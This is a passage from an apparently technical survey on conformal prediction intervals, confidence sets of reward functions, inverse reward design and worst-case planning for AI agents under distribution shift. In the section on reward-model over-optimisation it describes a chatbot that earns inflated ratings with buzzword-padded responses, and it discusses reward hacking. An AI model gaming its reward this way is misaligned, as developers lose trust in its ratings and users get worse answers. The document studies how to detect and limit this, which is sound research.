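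The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give every object a single score for each agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze had followed colour. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the two goals shared no features. If they did share a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of training could change its final preferences.

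Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history with good accuracy. Developers could use it to anticipate which of several possible goals an agent is likely to adopt, but not to determine which goal is right. Suppose an agent has learned to reach red crosses and now has to choose between a red plus and a blue cross. Training never assigned a reward to either object. Developers may be able to predict that the agent will choose the blue cross, but until they decide which object they want, there is no correct choice for a prediction set to cover.

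## Does coverage hold when the agent's own choices produce the inputs?

Prediction sets can fail even when the developers have settled what they want and each action's true reward stays the same. This can happen if the robot uses the reward model to choose its actions, because those choices determine which inputs the model rates.

### The best-looking of 20 actions

Suppose the robot can take 20 actions in a room and has a 90% interval for the reward of each. If the model's errors are independent, all 20 intervals contain the true reward with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the robot picked an action at random, the interval for that action would still contain the true reward 90% of the time. But a robot that takes the action with the highest predicted reward tends to pick one that the model overestimates.

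For example, suppose all 20 actions have a true reward of 5 and the model's errors are uniform between −1 and 1. The 90% interval is then the prediction plus or minus 0.9. The action with the highest prediction has the largest error, so its interval contains the true reward only if all 20 errors are below 0.9. The probability of this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. On average, the model overestimates the chosen action's reward by 0.905.

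The effect is smaller when the actions differ more. If one action were over two points better than all the others, the robot would choose it regardless of the errors, and coverage would return to 90%.

The simplest fix is to divide α by the number of actions. With α = 0.1 and 20 actions, each interval has at most a 0.5% chance of missing, so the chance that any of them misses is at most 20 × 0.5% = 10%. This bound holds even if the errors depend on one another, and however the robot chooses among the actions. But a finite interval at the 99.5% level requires 0.995(n+1) ≤ n, or at least 199 calibration cases, compared with nine for a single action. For 1,000 actions, the minimum is 9,999.

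Weighting also works here. If the developers trained the reward model on separate data, the robot's choice depends only on the inputs, so this is ordinary covariate shift. If the 20 actions are independent draws from the calibration distribution, the likelihood ratio is even known:

w(x) = 20 · F(x)¹⁹,

where F(x) is the probability that a random action has a lower prediction than x. (Action x wins if the other 19 all have lower predictions.) The weight is close to 20 for the highest predictions and close to 0 for average ones. The average of w² is 400/39, so 1,000 calibration cases have an effective sample size of about 97.

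| Interval | Covers a random action | Covers all 20 actions | Covers the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.9 (ordinary) | 90% | 12% | 36% |
| ±0.989 (weighted) | 98.9% | 81% | 90% |
| ±0.995 (α divided by 20) | 99.5% | 90% | 95% |

### Reward-model over-optimisation

In the example with 20 equal actions, choosing an overestimated action doesn't lower the true reward, but in other cases it can. Suppose a chatbot generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one that its reward model rates highest. Of the responses it generates, 99% are ordinary, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the reward model rates them exactly right. The other 1% are padded with buzzwords and have a true reward of 2, but the reward model rates them at 20.

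| Responses to choose from | Average rating of the chosen response | Average true reward | Coverage of the ordinary 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 99% |
| 10 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 90% |
| 100 | 16.3 | 4.9 | 37% |
| 500 | 19.9 | 2.1 | 1% |

Choosing from ten responses is a clear improvement. Choosing from 100 is slightly worse than returning a response at random, although the ratings suggest that the chatbot has become three times as good. This is reward-model over-optimisation, in which stronger optimisation keeps raising the predicted reward while the true reward falls. The reward model is the same in every row, and its average error on random responses is only 0.18 points, so a test on random responses would hardly reveal the problem.

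Weighting would widen the interval enough to include the true reward of a padded response. With N = 100, padded responses make up 63% of the chosen ones, so each padded calibration case gets a weight of about 63. This raises the threshold from 0 to 18, and the interval around a rating of 20 then includes the true reward of 2. But ordinary responses also get intervals of ±18, which are useless for choosing between them.

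Training a chatbot on the ratings can shift its responses much further than choosing among 100 of them. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), so developers can calculate how much more likely a response has become by multiplying the ratios of new to old probability for each token. But the product can become very large. If training makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times as likely. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for weights over long sequences of actions.

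### When the training data determine the next input

The weights in these examples are valid because the calibration cases played no part in the choice. But labels are often too scarce for a separate calibration sample, so users want to train and calibrate on the same cases. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies this situation in protein engineering. An engineer measures the fitness of some proteins, such as how brightly they glow, trains a model on the measurements, and uses it to design a protein that should be fitter.

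They call the resulting shift feedback covariate shift. It arises in three steps:

1. Nature produces independent training cases from the calibration distribution.
2. The training cases determine a new distribution of inputs, usually through a model trained on them.
3. The new input comes from that distribution, and its label has the same relation to the input as before.

Step 3 rules out concept shift, since a protein's brightness doesn't depend on why someone made it. But the new input now depends on the training cases, and the proof for ordinary weights assumes the two are independent.

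An example shows where that proof fails. A robot tosses a coin to choose between a mop and a vacuum cleaner for its first room. If the result is good, it uses the same tool in the second room with probability 90%. If the result is bad, it tosses the coin again. Suppose the bag holds a good result with the mop and a bad result with the vacuum cleaner. Which of the two came second?

- If the mop came first, the robot switched to the vacuum cleaner with probability 10%.
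- If the vacuum cleaner came first, the robot switched to the mop with probability 50%.

The other factors are the same in both orders, so the mop case has probability 5/6 of being the new one. Ordinary weights give two different answers for the same bag, neither of them 5/6, because they use the distribution that produced the actual second choice. If the mop came first, that distribution is 90% mop, so the mop case gets a weight of 0.9. If the vacuum cleaner came first, it is 50% mop, so the weight is 0.5.

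The correct weights take into account that a different first case would have led to different behaviour. For a set D of labelled cases, let q_D be the distribution from which the agent would draw its next input after training on D, and let

v(x; D) = q_D(x)/p(x).

To test a candidate label y for a new input x, Fannjiang and colleagues give training case i a weight proportional to v(X_i; D_i), where D_i is the training set with case i replaced by the new case (x, y). The new case gets a weight proportional to v(x; D), where D is the actual training set. Each case's score is its error under a model trained on all the other cases. With these weights, coverage is at least 1−α for any model whose training ignores the order of the cases, if overlap holds for every possible training set.

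The calculation can require training many models because the candidate label is part of the training set. With 96 training cases and 111 candidate labels, one prediction set would require 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression, requires only 97 because each prediction changes linearly with the candidate label. The likelihood ratios are often easy to obtain, since the engineer chose both the procedure that produced the training proteins and the one that produces new designs.

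If replacing one training case barely changes the agent's behaviour, ordinary weights are nearly right. Using a separate calibration sample makes them exactly right, because the trained model then doesn't depend on the calibration cases.

### Designing brighter proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Other researchers had measured the red and blue brightness of all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of the two, so the true label of every possible design was known, apart from simulated measurement noise.

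In each trial, they trained a ridge regression on 96, 192 or 384 random proteins and drew one new design with probability proportional to exp(λ · predicted brightness). A larger λ means stronger optimisation, and λ = 0 means a random choice. They ran 2,000 trials for each setting with a coverage target of 90%.

For blue brightness, coverage stayed close to the target and never exceeded 92.4%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary. Even so, with λ = 6 and 96 or 192 training proteins, many intervals were uninformative because they contained every brightness in the dataset. Ordinary weights, which have no coverage guarantee here, often gave even wider intervals, so their error was conservative in this experiment but is not guaranteed to be elsewhere.

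The intervals also showed when to stop optimising. Predicted red brightness kept rising as λ increased, so the predictions alone gave no reason to stop at λ = 2. Beyond that point, however, the lower end of the interval became less likely to exceed the true brightness of one of the original proteins. For blue brightness, stronger optimisation continued to help up to λ = 6.

A second experiment used over eight million labelled variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy, which left enough data for a separate calibration sample of 10,000. Randomised conformal prediction with ordinary weights gave coverage very close to 90% at every optimisation strength λ. Almost no prediction sets were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7.

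### Several rounds of choices

An agent that keeps learning adds each new case to its data and then chooses again. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) extend the method to this setting in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. They observe that the bag argument doesn't need any form of exchangeability. For any joint distribution with a density, comparing the densities of the possible orderings gives the probability that each case is the newest. Using these probabilities as weights gives coverage of at least 1−α.

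If the relation between input and label is fixed, the label probabilities appear in every ordering and cancel. What remains is the agent's own probability of choosing each input, given the cases before it:

P(case i is the newest | the bag) = Σ_{orderings ending in i} Π_j q(x_j | earlier cases) / Σ_{all orderings} Π_j q(x_j | earlier cases).

The agent's designer knows these probabilities, so nobody has to estimate a likelihood ratio, but the number of orderings makes the exact weights hard to compute. After 32 random cases, the fifth choice requires 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37 terms, or about 52 million. Prinster and colleagues keep only the factors for the last few choices. Keeping two reduces the number of terms to 36 × 37 = 1,332, but the weights are then approximate, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

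They tested this shortcut on the same fluorescent proteins, starting with 32 random ones and adding one design in each of five rounds. They used λ = 8 and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Their method kept coverage above the 90% target in every round, for both red and blue fluorescence. With Fannjiang and colleagues' weights, which account for only one round of feedback, coverage fell below the target in rounds two to four. Unweighted intervals also lost coverage.

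In another test, the agent chose the inputs it was most uncertain about, to learn faster. It started with 64 training and 16 calibration cases and made 70 choices. Intervals whose weights kept three factors maintained 90% coverage on four datasets, including the airfoil measurements, across 350 repetitions. Coverage of the unweighted, one-round and adaptive intervals fell below that level.

Gibbs and Candès's adaptive intervals widen after each miss. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) identifies a further weakness of such methods when the agent's prediction sets guide its actions. The agent observes outcomes only for the actions it takes, so its choices bias the record of hits and misses. For example, a robot that polishes floors only where it expects to do well learns nothing about its errors elsewhere.

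Some of Prinster and colleagues' intervals were infinite because the agent had chosen inputs too unlike its data. To prevent this, they capped the agent's preference for any one input before each choice, using the highest cap that would keep a new case's share of the one-round weights below α. All the intervals were then finite, and coverage held for all 70 choices. The cap sometimes slowed the agent's learning at first, but it loosened as the agent collected data.

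*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) goes further and uses reweighted calibration data to choose the policy itself. Its practical weights only approximate the exact ones, however, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that the relation between the two has not been analysed theoretically. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) allows for errors in the weights by widening its predictions to fit every set of weights within a stated margin, but the user has to supply a margin that contains the true weights.

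### Intervals for a chatbot's rewards

A protein's brightness is a measurable label, and the agent in these experiments makes at most 70 choices. A chatbot in training generates far more responses, and its reward model learned from human ratings. Pan and colleagues use conformal intervals here to limit the influence of unreliable ratings. In each group of responses to a prompt, they multiply a response's effect on training by

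s²/(s² + u²),

where s² is an estimate of how much true rewards vary within the group and u² is a noise variance calculated from the width of that response's interval. With s = 2, a response with u = 1 keeps 80% of its influence and one with u = 6 keeps 10%. In their example of four responses, a wide interval around the padded response's rating of 20.0 would stop it from dominating the update.

This works only if the interval is wide for padded responses. The coverage theorem does not guarantee this, because optimisation breaks the theorem's exchangeability assumption by favouring overestimated responses and by changing which responses the chatbot produces. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shift during training may make the intervals less reliable.

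Even where coverage holds, it applies to a rating rather than the true reward. In the three datasets, the rating is a score for helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm.

Their experiments measure something else again, namely whether narrow intervals identify accurate predictions. They rank test responses by uncertainty and calculate the average squared error on the more certain half:

| Label | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best other method | Pan and colleagues |
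|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| Overall quality | 1.481 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| Severity of harm | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

The method gives the lowest error on all three datasets, though only narrowly on the first two. But the test responses come from the same datasets as the training responses, so they don't include the strange responses that a chatbot might learn to produce. The comparison is also a weak test of weighted conformal prediction, one of the other methods, because there is no shift to correct. As expected, it scored about the same on helpfulness with weights (0.545) as without (0.544).

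Pan and colleagues don't report coverage or results from training a chatbot with the new weights. They say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, in which a system earns high ratings without doing what its developers want. Their experiments can't show this, because they don't measure how the reward model's error grows as a chatbot optimises against it.

### Coverage during policy training

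Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, do run conformal prediction inside the training of language models, but their purpose is to save computation. They use the same group-based training as Pan and colleagues. Generating a fixed group of 32 answers to every question wastes computation on easy ones. C-GRPO starts with two answers and forms a conformal set of the model's most frequent answers. If the set contains exactly one answer, it stops. Otherwise it continues to 4, 8, 16 and finally 32. Across six benchmarks, this reduced the number of generated answers by 49–70% with no loss of accuracy.

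For mathematics and science questions, the prediction set covers the reference answer, not a reward. A simple program gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer matches the reference answer, so there is no learned reward model to over-optimise, and the reward is correct as long as the reference answer is.

Fayyazi and colleagues also calibrated the thresholds on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, with a target of 88%, and then tested them on increasingly different questions.

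| Test questions | Estimated distance from GSM8K | Lower bound on coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Coverage fell by 17.5 points even though every question kept its correct answer. Weighting could not have corrected this, because GSM8K contains no graduate-level science questions to weight more heavily.

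Fayyazi and colleagues obtain the lower bound by subtracting the total variation distance from the target coverage, with a small allowance for sample size. Actual coverage exceeded the bound in every row. However, they estimated the distance from only three features: how often the model solves the questions, how much its answers vary in length, and how many words the questions share with the calibration set. School arithmetic problems are easy to tell apart from graduate physics questions, so the distance between the full distributions must be close to 1, and a bound based on it would guarantee nothing.

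C-GRPO also has a selection effect, because it chooses among five group sizes after looking at the answers. The correction is to divide the allowed error rate by the number of options, as with the robot's 20 actions. For a target of 88%, each of the five sets would need a level of 97.6%. Fayyazi and colleagues prove that this works but didn't use it in their experiments, so the guarantee there allows an error rate of up to 5 × 12% = 60% for the chosen set. They expect the true rate to be much lower, because a question that fails at one group size usually fails at the others too.

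To keep up with the changing model, they recalibrated every 50 training steps, using the current model's new answers to the same 200 questions. On the kinds of questions used for calibration, coverage never fell more than 0.2 points below the target at any group size. The target itself depends on how many of the questions the model can solve, and in one set of results it was 84% for GSM8K but only 44% for GPQA-Diamond. Reusing the questions creates a feedback loop, because the thresholds affect training, which changes the model whose answers to those questions set the next thresholds. The theorem assumes a fixed model and fresh calibration questions.

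Such frequent recalibration is practical because labeling answers with an answer key takes almost no work. The program checked 38,400 calibration answers in 300 training steps. A reward model has no answer key, so to recalibrate it on a chatbot's latest responses, people would have to rate new responses each time, including those the chatbot has learned to make look good.

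## Can a guarantee for a set of reward hypotheses carry over to a new situation?

If people can't rate new cases every time the situation changes, developers need a guarantee that doesn't depend on where the new cases come from. They can get one by covering the reward function itself instead of individual rewards. The developers list candidate reward functions and discard those that the old ratings rule out. Each remaining function is a reward hypothesis. It fits the old ratings and also assigns rewards in situations that nobody has rated.

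### Covering a function instead of a case

Suppose the cleaning robot's developers have 20 old cases in which the robot removed something from the floor or left it there, and an inspector marked the result good or bad. They assume each mark has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. They count the marks that disagree with each candidate function and reject any candidate with five or more disagreements.

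When they test the true reward function this way, the only disagreements are the inspector's mistakes. Five or more mistakes in 20 marks have a probability of 4.3%, so the true function survives with a probability of over 95%, provided it was on the list. Statisticians call the surviving candidates a confidence set. In general, if a test rejects the true function with probability at most α, then the set of all candidates that pass contains the true function with probability at least 1−α. The length of the list doesn't matter here, because the guarantee depends only on the test of the true function. (A longer list does let more false candidates through.)

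| | Conformal prediction set | Confidence set of reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The label of a new case | The function behind the old labels |
| New cases | Must come from a stated distribution | Can be of any kind |
| The model | Can be wrong | The true function must be a candidate |
| Mistakes in the ratings | Need no model, but the set covers the rating, mistakes included | The test needs a model of them |
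| Picking the best-looking of many actions | Needs a correction | Needs no correction |

The confidence set's guarantee holds under any shift in the inputs because it depends only on one fixed function and the old cases. If the true function R is in the set, then at every input x the true reward R(x) lies between the lowest and highest values given by the set's members. This holds for all inputs at once, so it still holds for an action that the robot picked out of 1,000 because it looked good.

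No method can guarantee useful coverage at every input without assumptions, and the assumption here is the list of candidates. If the list contained every possible function, for any new input and any reward, some function would fit the old ratings perfectly and give that reward at that input, so the range at every new input would be unlimited.

With a shorter list, the set can be informative even in situations that have never occurred. Suppose every candidate adds up a fixed value for each task the robot completes. If sweeping a room is worth 3 and sweeping it and wiping the windows is worth 5, then wiping the windows alone must be worth 2, even if nobody has ever rated that. A conformal set would have no calibration cases for this situation. Lang and Forré prove more generally that, when rewards are sums over features, feedback determines the reward of every possible course of action if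 every feature combination that can occur is a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs about the observed cases. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the values add up.

### Hypotheses that agree on every familiar case

In the old buildings, every object on the floor was rubbish, so the functions "remove floor objects" and "remove rubbish" gave the same reward in every labelled case. Both functions therefore mismatch the same ratings, and the test either keeps both or rejects both. More ratings from those buildings wouldn't change this.

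Weighting the old cases doesn't help either. A weighted fit chooses the function r with the smallest value of

Σ_i w_i · loss(r(x_i), y_i),

where y_i is the rating of case i. If two functions agree at every x_i, each term of the sum is the same for both, whatever the weights are.

If the true function is a candidate, weighting may be a bad idea anyway. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that for a large class of such problems, an ordinary unweighted fit to the old cases attains the best error rate that any method can guarantee at deployment. Weighting is useful when no candidate is right everywhere and the user wants the one that fits best where the new cases are. The error of the unweighted fit is roughly proportional to

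Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n,

where I_S and I_T are matrices that measure how much a labelled case reveals about the model's parameters, in the old and the new distribution respectively. If some change in the parameters affects rewards only in new situations, I_S has no inverse and the formula gives no finite error. This is the position of the robot's developers, since nothing in the old cases distinguishes floor objects from rubbish.

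The guarantee fails outright if the reward function changes. The set still contains the function behind the old ratings, but the people in the new building want something else. Recording people's wishes as an input would keep the function fixed, but the list of hypotheses would then have to include one that depends on those wishes in the right way.

The guarantee also fails if the true reward function was never a candidate. Sometimes the developers would notice, because the test would reject every candidate and leave an empty set. But if a candidate matches the true function on all the old cases, it passes the test and the developers get no warning.

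### Acting on the worst case

A robot with several reward hypotheses still has to choose an action. Worst-case aggregation rates each action a by the lowest value that any hypothesis in the set C gives it:

L(a) = min over r in C of r(a).

The robot then takes the action a\* with the highest L. If the true reward R is in C, it is one of the functions in the minimum, so R(a) ≥ L(a) for every action. In particular,

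R(a\*) ≥ L(a\*) = max over a of L(a).

The set C contains R with probability at least 1−α, so the bound holds with at least that probability. No other rule can guarantee more from the set alone, because every action has a reward of at most L(a\*) under some hypothesis in the set, and that hypothesis might be true.

The argument extends to robots that are unsure what their actions will do. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses one confidence set for rewards and another for the effects of actions, and proves that its pessimistic estimate is a lower bound on the true value if both sets contain the truth. It also matters whether the minimum applies to values or to whole policies. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that the usual pessimism about values can be suboptimal. In one of its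 examples, rating whole policies by their worst case loses a negligible amount in one possible world and avoids a catastrophic error in another.

Suppose the robot enters a room where builders have left packaging and tools on the floor. It can do nothing, clear only the packaging, or clear everything. Both surviving hypotheses give +2 for clearing the packaging. For also clearing the tools, "remove floor objects" adds 3, while "remove rubbish" deducts 4 because tools aren't rubbish and the builders need them.

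A third function, "do not disturb work", agrees with the others in empty rooms but gives −20 for any clearing while people are working. The developers didn't think of it, but it would have passed the test because nobody was at work in the old rooms.

| | Do nothing | Clear everything | Clear packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove floor objects | 0 | +5 | +2 |
| Remove rubbish | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Worst of these two | 0 | −2 | **+2** |
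| Do not disturb work (omitted) | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Worst of all three | **0** | −20 | −20 |

With two hypotheses, the robot clears the packaging and calculates a lower bound of +2. If builders are at work and the omitted reward function is the true one, the actual reward is −20. The two hypotheses agree exactly on this action, so comparing them does not reveal the problem. With all three hypotheses, the robot does nothing, and the lower bound of 0 is correct.

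### Rewards need a reference point

The table makes an unstated choice by giving doing nothing a reward of 0 under every hypothesis. Adding 22 to every entry in the "do not disturb work" row gives 22, 2 and 2. Doing nothing still scores higher in that row by the same margin, but the worst case of clearing the packaging is now +2 while the worst case of doing nothing is still 0, so the robot would go in and disturb the builders.

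This matters whenever the zero point is arbitrary, for example when the labels are comparisons. If people only say which of two outcomes they prefer, their answers give information about differences between rewards but not absolute levels. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) deal with this in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by subtracting the reward of a reference behaviour. Their algorithm keeps every reward function that explains the recorded comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the reference.

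The reference behaviour (for the robot, doing nothing) has an advantage of 0 over itself under every hypothesis, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage is at least 0. If the true reward is in the set, the policy is at least as good as the reference.

A guarantee of doing well is harder to get than one of doing no worse than the reference. Zhan and colleagues show that with probability 1−δ, their policy falls short of any chosen target policy by at most a constant times

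C · κ · √(log(M/δ)/N).

N is the number of comparisons, M measures the size of the class of candidate reward functions, and κ is larger when people's choices respond only weakly to differences in reward. C compares a candidate's error on the target policy's behaviour with its error on the recorded behaviour. If a false candidate agrees with the true reward on all recorded behaviour but underrates the target policy relative to the reference, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem assumes that the true reward is one of the candidates.

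Records that cover every step of the target policy may still barely cover the whole sequence. Zhan and colleagues show that if each step can be twice as likely under the target policy as in the records, a sequence of ten steps can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. They also prove that when people compare whole sequences, the number of comparisons needed grows, in the worst case, with the ratio for the whole sequence.

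### Inverse reward design

The discussion so far takes the list of candidate reward functions as given. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) start from a single reward function written by a designer and infer which others she might have meant. They treat the written function, the proxy, as good evidence about the true reward only in the situations the designer had in mind.

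In their model, the reward of a route is w·φ, where φ lists how much of each feature the route contains and w gives the weight of each feature. A proxy leads the robot to choose certain routes in the training environment, and φ̃ is the average feature list of those routes. If the true weights are w, the designer picks this proxy with probability

exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Z(w) is the sum of the same expression over all the proxies the designer could have written. She is more likely to pick proxies that lead to good behaviour in training, and a larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior over w to give a posterior distribution over the true weights.

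Suppose the designer, Alice, had grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later encounters lava. No training route contains lava, whichever proxy she picks, so the lava entry of φ̃ is always zero and the weight on lava has no effect on w·φ̃ or Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. Alice's proxy gave lava no penalty, but the robot can infer that this is not evidence about the true lava weight.

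The effect of this uncertainty on the robot's behaviour depends on how it plans. Suppose the prior for the lava weight is uniform between −1 and 1. A robot that maximises expected reward uses the average weight of 0, so it walks across the lava as if it were certain the weight was 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

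They tested this in Lavaland, a grid world where the robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. There were four versions:

- The robot has an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, and the proxy ignores lava.
- Two sensors agree about every cell in training, but lava looks like the target to one and like grass to the other.
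- The robot receives only 50 raw numbers per cell, with no indicator for lava. The proxy is a linear regression on 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target.
- The robot receives the same raw numbers, but the proxy uses the output of a classifier trained on the three familiar types.

In the first two versions, inverse reward design reliably kept the robot off the lava, while a robot that took the proxy literally often entered it. In the second version, the robot using inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors recognised. Results with raw numbers were similar, but the classifier version was much harder for every method because the classifier had a good chance of misclassifying at least one lava cell as the target.

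Some of this success depended on planning details. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better than taking it once for the whole route. With separate minimums, each type of terrain needs only one sampled weight vector that penalises it, whereas a whole-route minimum needs a single vector that penalises all the dangerous types together. The reference point also mattered, and the average behaviour in training worked best of the three they tried. They made these choices after comparing the options on the first two versions, so the results there may somewhat overstate how well the method works. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists the same kinds of options for later work: a worst case per state, per trajectory, or relative to a baseline.

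A 95% posterior set contains the true weights 95% of the time if the true weights are drawn at random from the prior. For one particular true reward, the probability can be much lower, so the method doesn't give the guarantee of a confidence set. A sample from the posterior can also miss rare but important hypotheses. If hypotheses that penalize lava heavily hold 5% of the posterior probability, 50 independent samples include none of them with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

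Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the prior must include the true reward or something close to it. If the robot received each cell's colour as red, green and blue values, probably no linear function of them would express what Alice wants.

### Conservative mixing

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggests a softer form of caution for choosing among several extrapolations of a concept, which is to mix them with diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and each of two hypotheses gives one point per hour for a different task. The plain sum of the two scores is ten however the hours are divided, and a slight change in one hypothesis's points per hour would send all ten hours to one task. The sum of the logarithms is highest at five hours each, because a score near zero pulls it down sharply.

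Using logarithms also keeps the units of each reward from affecting how time is divided. If one hypothesis gave ten points per hour instead of one, the worst-case rule would assign only 0.9 hours to its task, giving both hypotheses 9.1 points. Maximizing the sum of logarithms would still assign five hours to that task, because multiplying a reward by ten only adds a constant to its logarithm.

Armstrong defends mixing on the grounds that the exact balance often matters little. Nobody knows how to weigh liberty against the absence of pain, but he thinks a vast range of trade-offs between them would lead to very good worlds. However, he gives no bound on how bad the result could be, and he calls the mix "more a placeholder than a full method".

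The zero point remains a problem because logarithms need positive rewards. In the example with three actions, if the developers add 3 to each reward in the first two rows and 21 to each in the third, the mix picks doing nothing. If they add 100 instead of 21 to each reward in the third row, it picks clearing the packaging.

Mixing also fails when hypotheses reward opposite things. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines someone who has always wanted a high bank balance. One hypothesis extends this wish for ever, and another reverses it after a certain date. After that date, any gain under one is a loss under the other, so no compromise is possible. Armstrong replies that a real reversal should have left traces in the person's behaviour or other preferences, and that without such evidence the robot should basically ignore the possibility. His answer relies on choosing which hypotheses to include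 in the mix, and the labelled cases don't determine that choice.

### Is the minimum too cautious?

The worst-case rule ignores how likely each hypothesis is. Suppose "do not disturb work" has probability q. Clearing the packaging then has an expected reward of

2(1 − q) − 20q = 2 − 22q,

which is positive as long as q is below 1/11, or about 9%. At q = 1%, doing nothing gives up 1.78 points per room on average. The worst-case rule does nothing even if q is one in a million.

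Armstrong makes this objection himself in *bayesianism versus conservatism versus goodhart*. His example has a trillion trillion variables, only one of which must stay positive for anything else to have value, and nobody knows which. Taking the minimum over all the possibilities treats every variable as essential. If one of them is already negative, following this rule would mean sacrificing nearly everything else for an infinitesimal chance of restoring it, so the loss has no limit. He argues that developers could build any good reason for using the minimum into the probabilities and penalties of an ordinary weighted average. He concedes that the minimum may be safer in practice if people are bad at specifying trade-offs.

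The weighted average has a different weakness in new situations, because it depends on the prior. The three hypotheses agree on every familiar case, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The robot's action depends on whether q is 1% or 20%, and ratings from the old buildings can't help determine q. A developer with good reasons for a prior should probably use it, but the result then relies on the developer's judgement and is not guaranteed. Neither rule helps if all the hypotheses omit a variable that people care about.

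The more practical worry is that the robot will do nothing. Adding a hypothesis to the set can lower an action's worst-case reward but never raise it. If the developers add enough hypotheses, everything the robot might do will score badly under at least one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, because the posterior is equally uninformative about both. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (2021) finds the same tension when sources of reward information conflict. A broader distribution over rewards protects against errors in the sources but makes the information less useful, and every method has to trade one against the other.

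Doing nothing can also be unsafe. If a pipe has burst, a reward hypothesis that penalizes water damage might give inaction a score of −50. When every action has a bad worst case, the lower bound is still valid, but it is too low to rule out a bad outcome.

### Asking people

The usual reply is that a robot with conflicting hypotheses should ask a question. A question is useful only if the hypotheses imply different answers and an answer could change what the robot does. Suppose the robot has all three hypotheses and asks whether to clear the tools along with the packaging. The answer eliminates one of the first two hypotheses, but "Do not disturb work" remains, so the robot does nothing either way. Asking whether to clear the packaging or do nothing is better, because the answer "clear it" would eliminate "Do not disturb work" and raise the guaranteed reward from 0 to +2.

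In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea by choosing questions that are informative about the best policy rather than about the reward function as a whole. They train several reward functions on the answers so far and estimate the value of recorded behaviour under each. They ask people to compare the two recordings whose estimated relative value differs most across the reward functions. To limit over-optimisation of the learned reward, they also give less weight to future rewards where the value estimates vary most. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, ten questions were enough for good results. But the questions compare existing recordings, so they can't cover a situation that nobody has recorded.

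*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends inverse reward design by asking the user questions. In one example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her shopping assistant's reward function until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Plain inverse reward design can learn that the nonstop flight was best, but not how she would rank the others. So the assistant asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would make it buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the assistant learns that she would pay more than the $2 difference to avoid flying overnight.

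They select the questions whose answers have the most expected information. This is the uncertainty about what Alice will say minus the part that is only noise in her answers. They tested the method on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on navigation in a grid with 20 objects. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better decisions in new environments than plain inverse reward design did, and actively chosen questions did better still.

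In these tests, a program simulated Alice's answers using the model the method assumed, and in most of them the true reward was one of a million candidates. The tests therefore show how quickly questions can narrow a list that contains the right answer. The questions also concern behaviour in the training environment. Overnight flights were on sale there, though the assistant never bought one. Alice's training maps had no lava, so comparing routes on those maps could not have revealed what she thinks of it.

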